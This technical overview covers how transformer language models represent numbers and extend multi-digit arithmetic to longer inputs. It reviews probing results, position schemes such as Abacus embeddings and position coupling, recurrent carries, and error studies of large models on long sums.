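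For numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, Fu and colleagues probed the last token in a middle layer. They did not include DeepSeek-V3 in this test. Accuracy was at least 96% for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and between 88% and 99% for 1,000, but every model tested was at chance for 7. Fu and colleagues stress that the last token alone doesn't identify the number. It always contains the last digit, though, which is enough for 2, 5 and 10. If a six-digit number splits into two three-digit tokens, the last token is also enough for 100 and 1,000. The remainder after division by 7 depends on the earlier tokens too.

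Periods of 2, 5 and 10 also stand out in how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM's number vectors showed these periods strongly, yet probes couldn't find the remainders in them. Vectors can therefore have a periodic pattern when averaged over many numbers without encoding each number's remainder in a form that a readout could use.

Training on addition alone can produce usable codes, depending on the tokens. With three-digit tokens, token $i$ of a long sum is

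$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Models trained on such sums, with up to nine digits per number, developed near-perfect codes for remainders by 2, 5 and 10. Models trained on sums that fit into one token did not, because nothing in those sums ever wraps round at 1,000. The periods also follow the way people write numbers. After training in base 15, the probes could read remainders by 3, 5 and 15.

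Small models' mistakes in multiplication may come from codes of this kind. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five models to multiply numbers of one to four digits without intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-2B was right 56.4 percent of the time. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity in 92.7 percent of cases, compared with 44.4 percent by chance. Its wrong answers differed from the true product by 1.1 percent on average, so the leading digits were usually right.

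Remainders by 4 could explain the tens digits, because the units digit and the remainder by 4 together determine whether the tens digit is odd or even. Fu and colleagues' probes read remainders by 4 fairly well in all eight of their models. Bolton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the Llama and Gemma models in their comparison showed no such pattern.

### Giving each digit its place

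The first remedies changed how the problems were written. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, put a letter before each digit, so that 653 + 49 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9. Digits that follow the same letter have the same place value. The letters double the length of the problem, and the model has to write them in its answer too.

In 2024 two groups moved this information into the position encoding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which use numbers written with the units first. The units digit of every number gets index 1, the tens digit index 2, and so on. The model adds a trained vector for each index to the digit's own vector. In 4,725 + 2,618, the 7, the 6 and the hundreds digit of the answer all receive the same added vector, which attention can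 match however far apart the digits are.

During training, the indices start at a random number from 1 to 100. After training, they start at 1. If the first index in training is 60, a 20-digit number uses indices 60 to 79. The random start trains the higher indices, as the random positions discussed earlier do, but keeps them consecutive.

A standard transformer with these embeddings, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, solved 92.9 percent of sums of longer numbers, up to 100 digits. Running the same layers twice, with the input added again at each layer, raised this to 99.1 percent.

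The scheme still can't go past its highest trained index. To reach 120 digits, McLeish and colleagues raised the largest random start to 101. A 20-digit sum can have a 21-digit answer, so training then reached index 121, which the answer to a 120-digit sum can need. The highest indices also appear rarely in training. With starts from 1 to 100, index 50 occurs in about 14 percent of training problems, but index 119 occurs in only about 0.1 percent, because it appears only when a 20-digit number starts at index 100. For this reason, the highest indices worked badly in models with a wider range.

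Abacus embeddings, which index each digit's position within its number, helped a sorting model handle longer numbers but not longer lists. Training covered lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. On numbers of up to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings reached 68.6 percent accuracy, compared with 55.3 percent for FIRE, a relative position scheme. On lists of up to 30 numbers, they reached 9.7 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for FIRE.

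### How far coupled positions reach

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method from the same month. The method first pads 653 + 49 to 653 + 049. If the random starting position is 6, the digits of each number get positions 6, 7 and 8. The model writes the answer, 0702, backwards as 2070, and these digits get positions 8, 7, 6 and 5, so digits with the same place value share a position.

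The researchers measured how long the numbers could become before the typical model's accuracy fell to 95 percent or below.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved reliably |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits, the longest tested |

These models had enough positions for 200 digits, and the random starts trained all of them. The length they could handle still grew with the training length, so trained positions are necessary but not sufficient. In a control experiment, models with ordinary consecutive positions and random starts also had all their positions trained, but they did not generalize well to longer sums. Attention dilution could be one of the remaining limits. Models trained on 30 digits with letters before the digits worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

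The attention of a small trained model shows why so little changes with length. To write a digit, one head attends to the two digits in its place. Another head finds the carry from the place below, where it attends to the two digits $a$ and $b$ and to the answer digit $s$ that the model has already written there. A carry occurs exactly when

$$s < a+b.$$

When the digits 5 and 4 are added, a written 9 means there is no carry, and a written 0 means a carry came in and another goes out. Each step therefore uses only five digits, however long the numbers are.

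Cho and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer by hand that adds numbers of up to $2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2\rfloor}-2$ digits with vectors of width $d$. At a width of 64, the maximum is more than 8 million digits, so the 200-digit limit in their experiments doesn't come from what one layer can represent.

### Several numbers, and methods without an index for each place

Adding a list of numbers requires a second kind of index. In their follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues let the model write down running totals, so that each step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. One index gives a digit's place, and the other shows which number or running total the digit belongs to.

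Training covered sums of up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. The typical model was at least 90 percent accurate when adding up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models that wrote the same running totals but used FIRE or no position encoding failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits. In multiplication, a model with three kinds of index was trained on 10-digit numbers and could multiply a 20-digit number by a 15-digit one with at least 78.6 percent accuracy. Each index must start at random values during training so that its higher values are trained too, and its largest value limits the problems the model can handle.

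Some newer methods don't train a separate vector for each place. Sadeghi and colleagues use number vectors with a slot for each decimal place. As the model writes each digit, it receives the slots it needs and applies the same learned maps to them, whatever their place. After training on up to 12 digits, it solved 92.5 percent of 20-digit additions and subtractions, while a model with digit tokens alone solved none.

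Their comparison also showed that a periodic code can stay within its trained range and still lose the number if the software rounds its input. A version that calculated sines and cosines from the whole number in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic scored zero at 20 digits. This format keeps only about 16 digits, so the last ones were lost before the calculation began.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a recurrent state to a transformer. When the model adds two numbers, this state only has to store whether there is a carry, so longer numerals never require a new value. The model was trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits and made no errors on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. The baseline transformer's failure was to be expected, because it used a learned table of 5,000 positions, and short inputs don't reach most of those positions unless they start at random points in the table.

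| Method | Digits in training | Digits in the test | Accuracy | Dependence on higher indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus with repeated layers | 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% | random starts must train them |
| Position coupling | 30 | 200 | above 95% | random starts must train them |
| Running totals with two indices | 10, in up to 10 numbers | 30, in up to 30 numbers | at least 90% | random starts must train both kinds |
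| Slots read place by place | 12 | 20 | 92.5% | no separate vector for each place |
| Recurrent carry | 10 to 40 | 1,000 | 100% | none for the carry |

*Position as Probability* (2025) lists another method that doesn't use digit indices. The method fixes biases in the attention scores and, after training on 6-digit sums, achieved perfect accuracy on 50-digit sums.

All of these results come from models built for arithmetic. According to a survey by Ni (2026), *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, changes such as Abacus embeddings often can't be applied to a large model after pretraining. More varied number examples and written-out intermediate steps help large models more consistently.

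### Long sums in current language models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Without tools, every model became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or miscopying the result.

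Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5. In the first, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. In the second, it failed to carry when a column added up to 10 or carried when a column added up to 9.

Unclear digit positions would cause shifts, and tokenization seems to contribute to them. GPT-5 splits a number from the left into groups of three digits, with any remaining one or two digits in a shorter last group. It was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, so that every group was full.

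Carry mistakes need no new position to become more common. Bie and colleagues found that they occurred largely independently of one another. If the model gets each difficult carry wrong with probability $p$, it survives $n$ of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of columns contain a difficult carry. If a model got 1 percent of these carries wrong, 96 percent of 20-digit sums would be free of such mistakes, compared with 82 percent of 100-digit sums and 13 percent of 1,000-digit sums. This calculation assumes the same error rate at every position, so falling accuracy on longer sums doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate.

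By late 2026 the strongest models had become much more reliable. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten of them on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model had up to 32,768 tokens of output. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. The three made errors only on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, solving 37, 36 and 27 of them respectively.

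The three wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol were complete and looked just like right ones. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 problems and usually failed because they ran out of tokens. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without written working and only 3 with it. Since the longest sums in these models' training are unknown, the test measures how reliable they are on long sums but not how far they extrapolate.

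Mohsenvand also trained that smallest model to solve all 220. The model receives only three cells of a sheet at a time, for example two digits and a carry. It returns a digit, the next carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes them down and moves the view. Longer numbers require more steps but no new views. Addition uses only 242 different views, and all the procedures together use 2,446.

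A computer-checked proof shows that such a model is right at every length if and only if it is right on every view that can occur. The model was right on all 2,446 of these views. The guarantee depends on the program lining up the digits, which the other methods do with digit indices.

No finite test can give the same guarantee if the model also reads its earlier steps, as it does when it writes out its working. Mohsenvand's counterexample relies on attention dilution. One head gives most of its weight to the first token, and each later step adds a little to the score of a wrong answer. As the run grows, the wrong answer eventually gets the highest score, and this can happen just beyond the longest run tested.
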